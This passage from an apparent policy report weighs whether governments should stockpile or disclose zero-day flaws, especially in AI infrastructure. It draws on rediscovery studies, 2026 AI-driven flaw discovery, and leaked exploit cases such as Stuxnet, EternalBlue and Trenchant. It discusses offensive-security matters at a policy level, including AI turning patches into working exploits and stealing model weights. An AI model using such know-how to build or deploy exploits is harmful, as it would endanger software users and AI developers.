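| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscovered flaws were reported a second time within about a month. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscovered flaws took longer than six months. These flaws usually had one repeat report, but one had eleven.

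These figures correct the first version of the study, from July 2017, which had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automatic testing system had reported some Chrome flaws twice. In that version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile. They suggested that others rediscovering flaws that the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this estimate in October because no public research showed how the government's flaws differed from ordinary ones.

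The corrected rates still contain errors in both directions. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. OpenSSL's rate of 3.5 per cent is therefore almost certainly too low. Rates can be too high because some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward. Researchers also follow one another's work, so two who find the same flaw may not have done so independently.

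### Why the studies differ, and what both miss

Herr and colleagues thought RAND's yearly figure of about 6 per cent was too low, and they objected even more strongly to its 90-day figure. Using BUSBY's average lifetimes removes much of the disagreement, because the resulting 13.5 per cent lies between the rates for Chrome and Firefox. The match is partly coincidental, since the two teams measured different things.

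BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits, while makers' records include many that nobody could easily use. Less serious flaws also seem to attract more finders. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws but 28.1 per cent of those one level down. An agency that keeps only its best flaws should therefore expect fewer rediscoveries than a browser maker sees.

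The time allowed for rediscovery also differs. BUSBY's flaws stayed open for years, whereas the count in a maker's records stops when the fix comes out, which may take only a week for an open-source project. Even so, second parties had reported 13.9 per cent of Android's flaws within a month. Ablon and Bogart also noticed that when outsiders found one of BUSBY's flaws, they often did so within the first year. A new flaw may therefore be more likely to be rediscovered than one that has stayed secret for several years, perhaps because new code or a new technique draws many people to the same place. The break-even model used a constant rate, so it could understate the risk in the first few months.

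Neither team could count people who found a flaw and kept it secret. If a Chinese agency had held half of BUSBY's flaws, the analysts would still have counted those exploits as alive. In the break-even model's terms, both studies mostly measure *f*, the rate at which friendly parties find flaws, and provide little evidence about *h*, the rate at which hostile parties find them. Ablon and Bogart used public discovery as a stand-in for discovery by a rival and called this a weak assumption. They thought the overlap between two secretive groups could be higher, because such groups use similar methods. It could also be lower, because a group with a few exploits for a product has little need to find more.

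Herr and colleagues mention a small sample from a real agency's stockpile, five serious flaws that NSA tools exploited before a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the tools. Other attackers had already used one of the five, and the software's maker had fixed it. That gives a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, but Herr and colleagues advise treating the figure sceptically because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stockpile the five represent.

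Neither study singled out AI components. HackerOne, another reward company, ran a simulation with researchers at Harvard and MIT that offers indirect evidence. It produced a rediscovery rate of 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for heavily tested software. Serving programs such as vLLM are only a few years old and change often, so they are probably closer to the immature software. For GPUs, the nearest evidence is the three similar memory attacks of April 2026.

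### What AI systems found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

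Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The break-even model's fast and slow discovery rates also differ by a factor of ten, although these finders were all friendly.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Most of the model's findings were still waiting for a person to check them:

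| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The number reported includes some flaws that maintainers had asked to see before anyone had checked them. For those, Anthropic relied on the model's own rating.

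In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a post for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. By then there were 26,153 findings of all severities, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. It listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity couldn't explain the difference. The model had also overstated how serious the flaws were. Where both ratings were available, it had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

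Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company had released too few details for outsiders to judge its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the flaws Mythos found are harder to keep secret, because more parties could find them with the models they already have.

The ledger gives limited evidence of how often someone else finds the same flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and two entries marked as duplicates. If all 18 are among the 202 fixed flaws, other people had dealt with about 9 per cent of these while Anthropic was still preparing its reports. The 20 cases make up only 0.7 per cent of the whole ledger, but maintainers hadn't yet dealt with most of the other entries, so more duplicates may appear. Some of the 18 may have disappeared when a maintainer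 rewrote the code for another reason. Garrity expected more such cases as the unreported findings aged.

### Several finders at once

Stories from the spring of 2026 suggest much faster rediscovery. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free. When Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported it in April, the company that received his report told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. An employee who sorted such reports said that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days.

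Anand asked how many people might have found the flaw and kept quiet, if ten honest researchers had found it before him. One flaw with eleven reporters isn't enough to estimate how often people find the same flaw, without knowing how many flaws in the same shop had only one reporter. Some flaws also drew many reports before AI tools were common. The flaw with eleven repeats in Herr and colleagues' data had twelve reports in all, though they didn't say how quickly the reports arrived. A flaw that makes everything free is also much easier to notice than most flaws that an intelligence agency would keep.

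A more relevant case is Linux, the operating system on most AI clusters. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that an AI scan had found in about an hour. With a very short script, an attacker could use it to take full control of a machine running almost any version of Linux released since 2017. According to The Decoder, Iranian attackers were using it within days.

A week later another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, was preparing to publish a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. He had agreed with Linux distributors to keep the details secret for five days while they prepared fixes. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

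The Linux case shows how little time private disclosure may provide, even for a component that every laboratory runs. But people probably take longer to find an average flaw. Copy Fail had just drawn attention to weaknesses in Linux, and researchers tend to look for similar flaws after one is published. Ablon and Bogart heard the same from the exploit writers they interviewed, one of whom compared it to children's football, where everybody runs after the ball. A flaw that an agency keeps secret in a little-studied part of a GPU driver would not attract this attention until somebody published a similar one.

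AI tools could make rediscovery more common even when few people are looking. Two teams that give the same model the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart warned in 2017 that several people could find even a deeply hidden flaw if everyone used the same methods. Rival agencies might train their own models and search in different ways, but they can all search the same code in open-source components such as PyTorch.

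### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

The value of reporting a flaw depends partly on how many others remain. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes one an attacker might otherwise have used, but if they are dense, the repair makes little difference because the attacker finds another. Dan Geer, a security specialist at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, asked whether one could count the flaws in a program as one might count frogs in a pond.

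Suppose a driver has 100 usable flaws, all equally hard to find, and a rival has found 20 of them. Any flaw that an American agency finds has a 20 per cent chance of being among the rival's, so disclosing it has the same chance of depriving the rival of a flaw it could use. If the driver has 10,000 such flaws and the rival has still found 20, the chance is only 0.2 per cent. Keeping the flaw secret is also safer in that case, since the rival probably doesn't have it. If AI tools let the rival find ten times as many flaws, the chance would rise to 2 per cent for the driver with 10,000 flaws, and the rival could find all 100 flaws in the other.

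Some flaws are easier to find than others, so two agencies will share more of the easy ones than this calculation suggests. A program can therefore have many flaws and still have a high rate of rediscovery. HackerOne's simulation of immature software would fit this pattern. Conversely, Ablon and Bogart noted that the low overlap they found could mean that flaws were plentiful, very hard to find, or both.

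Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, questioned whether finding and fixing flaws brought much long-term benefit. Ablon and Bogart list Schneier among those who thought flaws were plentiful. Geer thought they were scarce enough that the US government could buy up most of those on the market.

Code that people have searched repeatedly offers the best test of whether the supply of flaws is limited. Ozment's Cambridge dissertation found evidence that the rate of discovery in OpenBSD was falling over time, as it would if repairs were using up a limited supply. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* likewise argues that if flaws were practically endless, a powerful new model like Mythos should have found a thousand very old ones in OpenBSD instead of one. However, Anthropic presented that flaw, which was 27 years old, as the oldest it had found, which leaves open how many younger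 ones OpenBSD had.

Firefox provides evidence that flaws are not scarce. Its maker, Mozilla, had tested the browser automatically for years and paid outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic, Mozilla then fixed 271 flaws in version 150 that it had found with Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier scan had missed far more flaws than it found. This tenfold increase between two models makes it doubtful that the several hundred flaws in Firefox are a sign of scarcity, as MTS takes them to be.

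The two sets of results are consistent if the supply of flaws depends on the searcher's method. The flaws that a given method can find may run out, as they seemed to be doing in OpenBSD, until a better method finds more. Disclosure then helps most against a rival whose tools are about as good as one's own, because both sides can find the same limited set of flaws. It helps less against a rival with a better model, which can find flaws that the defenders' model can't. As MTS suggests, using a stronger model to scan code that Mythos has already helped to repair would be a good test of how many flaws are left.

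The AI stack probably has more flaws for its size than OpenBSD, because frameworks and serving programs change quickly and contain code copied from one another. Mature, slowly changing parts of the stack would be more like OpenBSD, so disclosing a single flaw in them would do more good.

### Shorter-lived secrets and cheaper replacements

As the break-even model suggested, AI tools shorten the time a government's flaws stay secret but also make them easier to replace. Writing exploits was already fairly quick. BUSBY needed a median of 22 days after finding a usable flaw, though one exploit took more than two and a half years. MTS notes that Anthropic's earlier models could find flaws but rarely managed to exploit them, whereas Mythos can do both. An agency that can replace a lost driver exploit in a few days has less reason to object when the review board wants to disclose the flaw.

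An agency that discloses a flaw in the driver can replace it more easily if many others remain. When flaws are dense, rivals also seldom find the same ones, so the agency loses little by disclosing a flaw and risks little by keeping it. When flaws are sparse, the chip maker can use the same AI tools to remove most of the possible replacements. Each remaining secret is then more valuable to the agency, but a rival is also more likely to find it, so the choice between keeping and reporting it becomes harder.

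Stockpiling several exploits for the same product also makes less sense than it used to. Even in 2017, Ablon and Bogart thought that a few in reserve might be enough, and that an agency could report similar flaws to the maker as long as they didn't lead the maker to the one the agency was using. An agency with a good model could keep even fewer and search again when it needed one. In software that changes as fast as vLLM, this would also avoid storing exploits that the next version might break. Ablon and Bogart found several flaws that new versions had removed without anyone noticing they were flaws.

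An agency with the best model could have something close to NOBUS, because only it could find certain flaws, but that lead may not last long. MTS reported that Anthropic expected other laboratories to build models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By early June, less than two months after Mythos was announced, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched it by some measures. By the time the VEP board first reviews its decision to keep a flaw that only the best model could find, several states may be able to find it too.

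### Slow repair

All of these arguments assume that reporting a flaw leads to a fix, but in 2026 finding flaws became much faster while fixing them did not. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May, 14 per cent had been fixed. The company said that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes released without an announcement. It also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

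People using AI tools also send maintainers large numbers of supposed flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary, and each one takes time to check. MTS reported that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, had stopped paying rewards for reports because of this. Even with Mythos, one of the better tools, only one of the five findings that curl's maintainer received was a real security flaw.

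Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for this purpose, its customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that a flaw in NVIDIA's driver might be fixed sooner than one in an open-source project with few maintainers.

Flaws can also stay secret without anyone deciding to keep them secret. On 22 May, Anthropic had a backlog of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet managed to report. For the people running the software, the effect was the same as if an agency had kept the flaws secret, because the maintainers didn't know about them and others might find them in the meantime.

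AI tools can also make the patch gap more dangerous. After the makers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released several security updates, Anand used a language model to compare the old and new code. The Decoder reported that he had a working exploit in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced engineers days.

A government that wants its disclosures to protect anyone will therefore have to do more than report the flaw. It could include a tested fix with its report, which would spare the maintainers much of the work. It could also warn large AI developers to be ready to update the day the fix comes out. Both would take staff time, and an agency that finds hundreds of flaws would have to choose which ones to spend it on.

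## Cases in which secret flaws escaped their holders

Instead of finding a flaw itself, a rival can steal the holder's exploit, buy a stolen copy or capture one in use. The rediscovery studies don't cover these routes, but the hostile rate *h* in the break-even model does. Agencies don't publish their losses, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases, nearly all involving tools made for the United States or its allies.

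### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI project. Its makers wanted to hold back another state's technology programme, and they reached it through Windows, which their own countries also ran. (Researchers and journalists widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.)

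The security company Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011, lists four Windows flaws that Microsoft hadn't fixed when the Stuxnet worm used them. One, in how Windows handled shortcut files, let the worm run when somebody opened an infected USB drive. Another, in the service that manages printers, let it spread between computers. The other two gave it higher privileges on a machine it had already reached, as the imagined GPU driver flaw would.

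The printer flaw was public. In April 2009 the security magazine Hakin9 published a method of attacking the printer service, and Raiu (2010), in slides for a security conference, described it as exactly what Stuxnet used. Microsoft fixed the flaw only in September 2010, after Symantec had found it in the worm. For 17 months, anyone who read the article could have used the flaw, and under today's VEP charter an agency could have done so without any review.

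The shortcut flaw was also used before Stuxnet, in a malicious program from late 2008. Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* identified the program as Fanny, a spying worm built in July 2008 by the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers believed to be an NSA unit. Symantec's timeline lists it as a variant of Zlob, a common family of criminal software, which made it look as if criminals had rediscovered the flaw. Fanny also used a second zero-day that later appeared in an early version of Stuxnet. So the first known user of the shortcut flaw was probably Stuxnet's own maker or a close partner.

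Fanny still put the secret at risk. Kaspersky collected a copy in December 2008, about 20 months before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Fanny's makers had made part of it behave like ordinary criminal software, which may be why analysts ignored it. Kaspersky thought Fanny might once have infected as many as 50,000 computers, and a rival agency that examined any of them closely could have discovered the flaw.

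One rival, the Chinese-speaking hacking group Naikon, may have had the Windows shortcut flaw used to spread Stuxnet. Packet Storm's *Windows Bug Used To Spread Stuxnet Worlds Most Exploited* reports that Naikon used the flaw around 2009, but the date is uncertain because Kaspersky's own 2014 account put the first malicious use in July 2010.

Stuxnet escaped because it copied itself from machine to machine. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, and by September 2010 the worm was on about 100,000 computers, about 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Most of those probably suffered little direct damage, since the worm sabotaged only a particular kind of industrial controller. But an antivirus company reported the worm in June 2010, and other attackers learned of the shortcut flaw from the worm. By July, according to Kaspersky's *The echo of Stuxnet*, other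 malicious software was using the flaw, and Microsoft did not release a fix until 2 August.

For years, attackers kept using the LNK flaw that Stuxnet had exploited. Between November 2013 and June 2014, Kaspersky's products detected exploits for the flaw more than 50 million times on 19 million computers, with over 40 per cent of the detections in Vietnam. Threatpost reported that these exploits made up a quarter of all exploits that Kaspersky's users encountered in 2016. These figures are for detected exploits, many of which will have failed. Microsoft's fix had also been faulty. Security Affairs' *Microsoft tries to fix again LNK flaw exploited by Stuxnet* quotes an HP researcher who said that all Windows systems had remained vulnerable to the same attack for more than four years.

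If the holders had reported the shortcut flaw in 2008, they would have lost a way into machines that had no internet connection. Other users would have had a fix two years sooner, before the weeks in the summer of 2010 when criminals had the exploit and nobody had a fix. An earlier report would have done less for the millions of people who still weren't updating Windows in 2014, and Microsoft might have released the same faulty fix.

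### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

For more than five years, the NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Former employees described it in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 *Washington Post* story that ran in the Daily Herald. One compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". In the early years it often crashed the target's computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target.

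The agency understood the danger of keeping the flaw secret. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about it, and one former employee said that a target who discovered the exploit could have used it against the whole Department of Defense.

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA tools. How the group got them remains unclear, but former officials said the tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who allegedly removed almost the agency's entire collection. After the NSA learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) dates the warning to early 2017, several months after the first release. Microsoft published a fix in March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

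On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a worm that spread using EternalBlue, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil. NotPetya, a more destructive worm that used the same exploit, followed in June.

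Estimates of the damage are rough. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya in the billions of dollars each, while *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) puts WannaCry's in the hundreds of millions. NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, so EternalBlue doesn't account for all of its damage.

Defenders of the NSA reply that users had two months to install the fix before WannaCry arrived, so those who failed to install it share the blame. Slow patching certainly mattered, and it continued. Two years later, Shen (2019), in *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool*, reported that many American public school systems, and apparently Baltimore's city government, had still not acted on Microsoft's warning.

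But two months is much less time than five years. The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities* argues that an earlier warning would have let far more people update. It would also have protected some people who never install updates, because new computers and new versions of Windows would have come with the fix. And users had little idea that the fix was urgent. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* notes that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw but didn't tell the public how serious it was.

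The theft did separate harm because the Shadow Brokers published a finished exploit that a novice could use. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, criminals could have studied the fix and built their own exploit, but that would have taken skill, and each year they would have found fewer machines to attack. Earlier disclosure would therefore probably have prevented most of the damage, but the NSA would have given up five years of intelligence that one former employee called "unreal".

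American systems mostly escaped WannaCry, partly because the armed forces and many companies had replaced their most vulnerable software since the NSA began using the exploit. An official who counted only American losses might therefore have judged the secret worth keeping, even though the attack harmed hospitals in an allied country. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) charter that the White House published later that year did little to prevent such a judgment.

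### Two Chinese groups with NSA exploits

Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, got NSA exploits before the Shadow Brokers did. In March 2016 it attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that the group had used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool for keeping access to a computer.

Buckeye installed the tool by combining two Windows flaws. One was the group's own zero-day, and the other was a flaw that the NSA exploited with EternalRomance, a relative of EternalBlue. Symantec's best explanation was that Buckeye had recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. The group seemed to have only a few of the NSA's tools, which fits this explanation better than a theft of the whole collection.

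Buckeye needed both flaws to take control of a machine, so if the NSA had reported the one it knew about before 2016, the group's tool would have failed on updated computers. Microsoft didn't fix that flaw until a year after the first known attack, when the Shadow Brokers' theft had already forced the NSA to disclose it.

In the second case, the evidence points to copied files. Itkin and Cohen, of the security company Check Point, examined an exploit called Jian that another Chinese group, APT31, had used since at least 2015. It contained an unusual table of settings for different versions of Windows. They found the same table in two exploits from the Shadow Brokers' release. One of these, EpMe, attacked the same flaw as Jian and dated from 2013 or earlier. They concluded that APT31 had obtained the NSA's own files and built its copy in 2014, more than two years before the leak.

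EpMe gave a program with ordinary access full control of a Windows machine, so it served the same purpose as an exploit for the GPU driver flaw. The security team at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, caught Jian, APT31's copy of EpMe, and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. Itkin and Cohen read this as a hint that APT31 had attacked an American target, which would mean that a rival copied an exploit the United States had kept and used it against the United States. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2013, Jian would have worked only on machines without the update.

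The same set of tools contained EpMo, an exploit for another Windows flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2017, apparently without listing it in the public catalogue of flaws. Users had no way to tell that a stolen NSA exploit made this part of the update urgent.

### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it named Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016, and the CIA did not notice until WikiLeaks announced it had the tools.

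The range is wide because the CIA didn't monitor activity on the network where it developed the tools. Users shared administrators' passwords, and the agency had no effective controls to stop them from copying files to removable drives. The hacking unit had concentrated on building tools at the expense of protecting them, and had not prepared to limit the damage if they leaked.

The Vault 7 collection included undisclosed flaws in Windows, Android and iOS, according to TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump*. How long the CIA had kept them isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how much earlier it could have reported them.

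Joshua Schulte, a former CIA officer, received a 40-year sentence for the leak and other crimes. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) reported that, according to the Justice Department, the theft had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure doesn't include harm to people who used the affected products. No known outbreak on the scale of WannaCry followed, perhaps because WikiLeaks released mainly manuals and only limited source code. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have the finished versions of the tools, which the CIA had protected better.

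### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Governments also depend on the security of companies that sell them exploits. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the United States and selected allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency.

Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying up to ten years in prison (Insurance Journal, 2025). In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams admitted that Trenchant had lost $35 million. The US attorney said the tools could have given Russia access to "millions of digital devices".

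Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how the executive, Williams, copied Trenchant's code from a network with no internet connection to a portable drive. He made his first deal in April 2022. Trenchant learned only in October 2024 that a foreign broker was offering one of its components, and it then let Williams oversee the employee running the internal inquiry. Williams sold another exploit in June 2025, days before he met the FBI.

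His contracts also promised payments for keeping the exploits working. Such support can include finding a way around a software maker's fix, so a stolen exploit might soon have worked again after a fix.

At least some of the tools spread beyond the Russian buyer. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. The US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, identified the Russian buyer as the company Operation Zero and said it had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury did not name that user or any victims.

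Some researchers and journalists connect Trenchant with Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits. According to Google's account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026), the set spread during 2025 from a customer of a surveillance company to suspected Russian spies, who used it against Ukrainians, and then to a criminal group operating from China, which used it on a large scale. Most and possibly all of the flaws already had fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, so the later victims were probably running older software. The link to Williams is an inference, and VPNCentral's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* notes that Google named neither L3Harris nor the route by which the exploits spread.

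Once Trenchant knew in 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, its customers had little reason to keep the underlying flaw secret. The Justice Department's account of the sentencing doesn't mention whether anyone told the makers of the affected software. If the makers had fixed the flaws before 2022, Williams would have had much less to sell, but Trenchant's customers would also have lost the tools that relied on them.

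### What the cases can and cannot show

Secret flaws clearly do escape, through theft, through insiders and through the holder's own operations. Outsiders or the holder often took years to notice.

| What escaped | Route | First sign of the escape | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut flaw used by Fanny and Stuxnet | The holders' own worms | December 2008 | Mid-2010 |
| EpMe | Copied files, by an unknown route | 2014 | Public in 2021 |
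| Flaw behind EternalRomance | Probably captured network traffic | March 2016 | Public in 2019 |
| CIA tools in Vault 7 | An insider | Spring 2016 | March 2017 |
| EternalBlue | Theft, by an unknown route | Unknown | Between August 2016 and early 2017 |
| Trenchant's components | An insider | April 2022 | October 2024 |

The NSA may have learned of the two Chinese copies before the public did. Even so, delays this long prevent the VEP's rule for reopening cases early from working. In the Trenchant case, a board that reviewed its decision every year would have reconfirmed it twice before anyone noticed the theft.

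The break-even model treats each flaw as escaping separately, but a thief can take many at once, as Martin allegedly did at the NSA. A low rediscovery rate gives no protection against this. If the collection is larger, one theft does more damage, and the agency then has to ask makers to fix more flaws at the same time.

Outsiders cannot calculate a leak rate from these cases, however, because the number of flaws governments kept is secret. If 20 flaws had escaped over a decade, for example, that would be 10 per cent of a stockpile of 200 but 1 per cent of a stockpile of 2,000.

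The count of escapes is also incomplete, because a foreign agency that stole a stockpile would keep the theft secret, unlike the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks, which wanted publicity. The CIA's task force admitted that if a state had taken its data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The known cases are also not independent. EternalBlue, EpMe and the flaw behind EternalRomance all belonged to the NSA and escaped within a few years of each other, so they may reflect poor security or careless operations at one agency in one period. Agencies may guard their tools better today, as the CIA's task force urged, but the Trenchant thefts began five years after the task force's report.

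### What would carry over to a GPU driver or a cluster scheduler

An agency could limit the damage from a stolen flaw more easily if the flaw were in a data-centre component than if it were in Windows. Most powerful clusters belong to a fairly small number of companies and laboratories, so officials could telephone each one rather than rely on millions of people to notice an update. Large AI developers can also update faster than the school systems that were still exposed to EternalBlue in 2019.

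Organisations that use the same component would have to patch it very quickly once a secret flaw escaped. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations still take 243 days on average to install a fix. WannaCry's victims had far more than three hours' warning. Healey expects AI-driven defences to help mainly the few organisations with large budgets and mature security teams, along with those protected by major AI companies. A fast-growing AI developer may have the budget but lack a mature security team, and universities that use the same driver may lack both.

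The harm would probably also take a different form. A worm can't use a driver flaw to spread from one company to the next, because the attacker must already be running a program on each machine. The flaw would work more like EpMe, as a second step in a quiet intrusion. A scheduler flaw could give an attacker control of thousands of machines, but usually within one cluster, since developers don't normally let one another's schedulers connect. An outbreak like WannaCry is therefore unlikely, except perhaps among clusters left open to the internet.

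In some ways, a quiet theft is worse for an AI developer than an outbreak like WannaCry. WannaCry's victims knew at once that something was wrong, and those with backups could restore their files. A developer whose weights are quietly stolen would not know at once, and backups could not undo the theft. The government would also be less likely to learn that its secret flaw had escaped, because the attack would have fewer victims and be less visible.

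A rival AI laboratory is an especially risky place to use such an exploit. Buckeye seems to have rebuilt NSA tools from recorded traffic in 2016 or earlier, without today's AI models, which a leading laboratory could use to analyse whatever it captures. The exploit might then need little change to work on American clusters. Stuxnet's sabotage code worked only against a particular set of industrial controllers, so only its Windows exploits were worth copying. A GPU driver exploit would likewise be worth copying, because it would work on any cluster that ran the same driver. An agency that uses the exploit against a rival laboratory should therefore assume that the rival may have it from then on.

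## What intruders into AI systems have used

A rival gains little from finding or stealing a secret exploit if there are easier ways into an AI developer's systems. Keeping the flaw secret would then add less danger than the rediscovery studies and past leaks suggest. Public records of attacks on AI software mostly support this view, but they cover criminals much better than intelligence agencies.

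### Google's count of attacked flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software over this period, and more than 1,500 of them became public in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

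Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that about half of the 2026 flaws, 782, were in agent orchestration frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise. People use these frameworks to connect language models to tools and data, not to schedule jobs on computing clusters. Another 212 flaws were in serving software and related programs, including vLLM. The count is therefore a better guide to the risks for companies that build products on AI models than for those that train them.

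Nearly a quarter of the serving flaws came from interfaces that required no login or from servers that an attacker could trick into sending requests to other machines. An attacker could use such flaws to get past a firewall or copy saved models.

Google could confirm attacks on only a handful of the AI flaws, and it had not yet seen anyone use a zero-day against AI infrastructure. If "a handful" means five, attackers used about one in 415 of the AI flaws. The rate for all software flaws disclosed in 2026 was similar, at one in 431.

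For software in general, attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so most of the growth came from n-days. In the Record article *Google*, Greig (2026) quotes the researchers, who suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools study fixes than to look for new flaws.

Zero-days made up about 60 per cent of the exploited flaws in Google's count for 2026, but intruders may still rarely need them. Google counted flaws, not break-ins, and attackers can use one well-known flaw against thousands of victims. The count also appears to leave out attacks on flaws from earlier years, which are n-days by definition.

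The figures are incomplete. Google notes that when AI tools find flaws in a cloud company's own services, the company often fixes them without requesting an entry in the public catalogue. Model weights are often stored on such services, so outsiders may never hear about flaws in the systems that hold them.

Intrusions that nobody detects are missing too. Google's earlier review of zero-days, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 that attackers had used in 2025. All 90 had fixes by the time of the review, so the count leaves out any zero-day that an agency was still using successfully, which is the kind of flaw a policy of secrecy is meant to preserve.

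### How recorded intrusions began

The best-documented attacks on AI companies and AI software began in several ways, and only one clearly involved a zero-day.

| Case | What the intruder used | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2024 and 2025 | Ray clusters open to the internet | Misconfiguration |
| Langflow, March 2026 | A flaw made public less than a day earlier | N-day |
| LiteLLM's package, March 2026 | The makers' publishing token | Stolen credentials |
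| LiteLLM's server, by June 2026 | A flaw made public in April | N-day |
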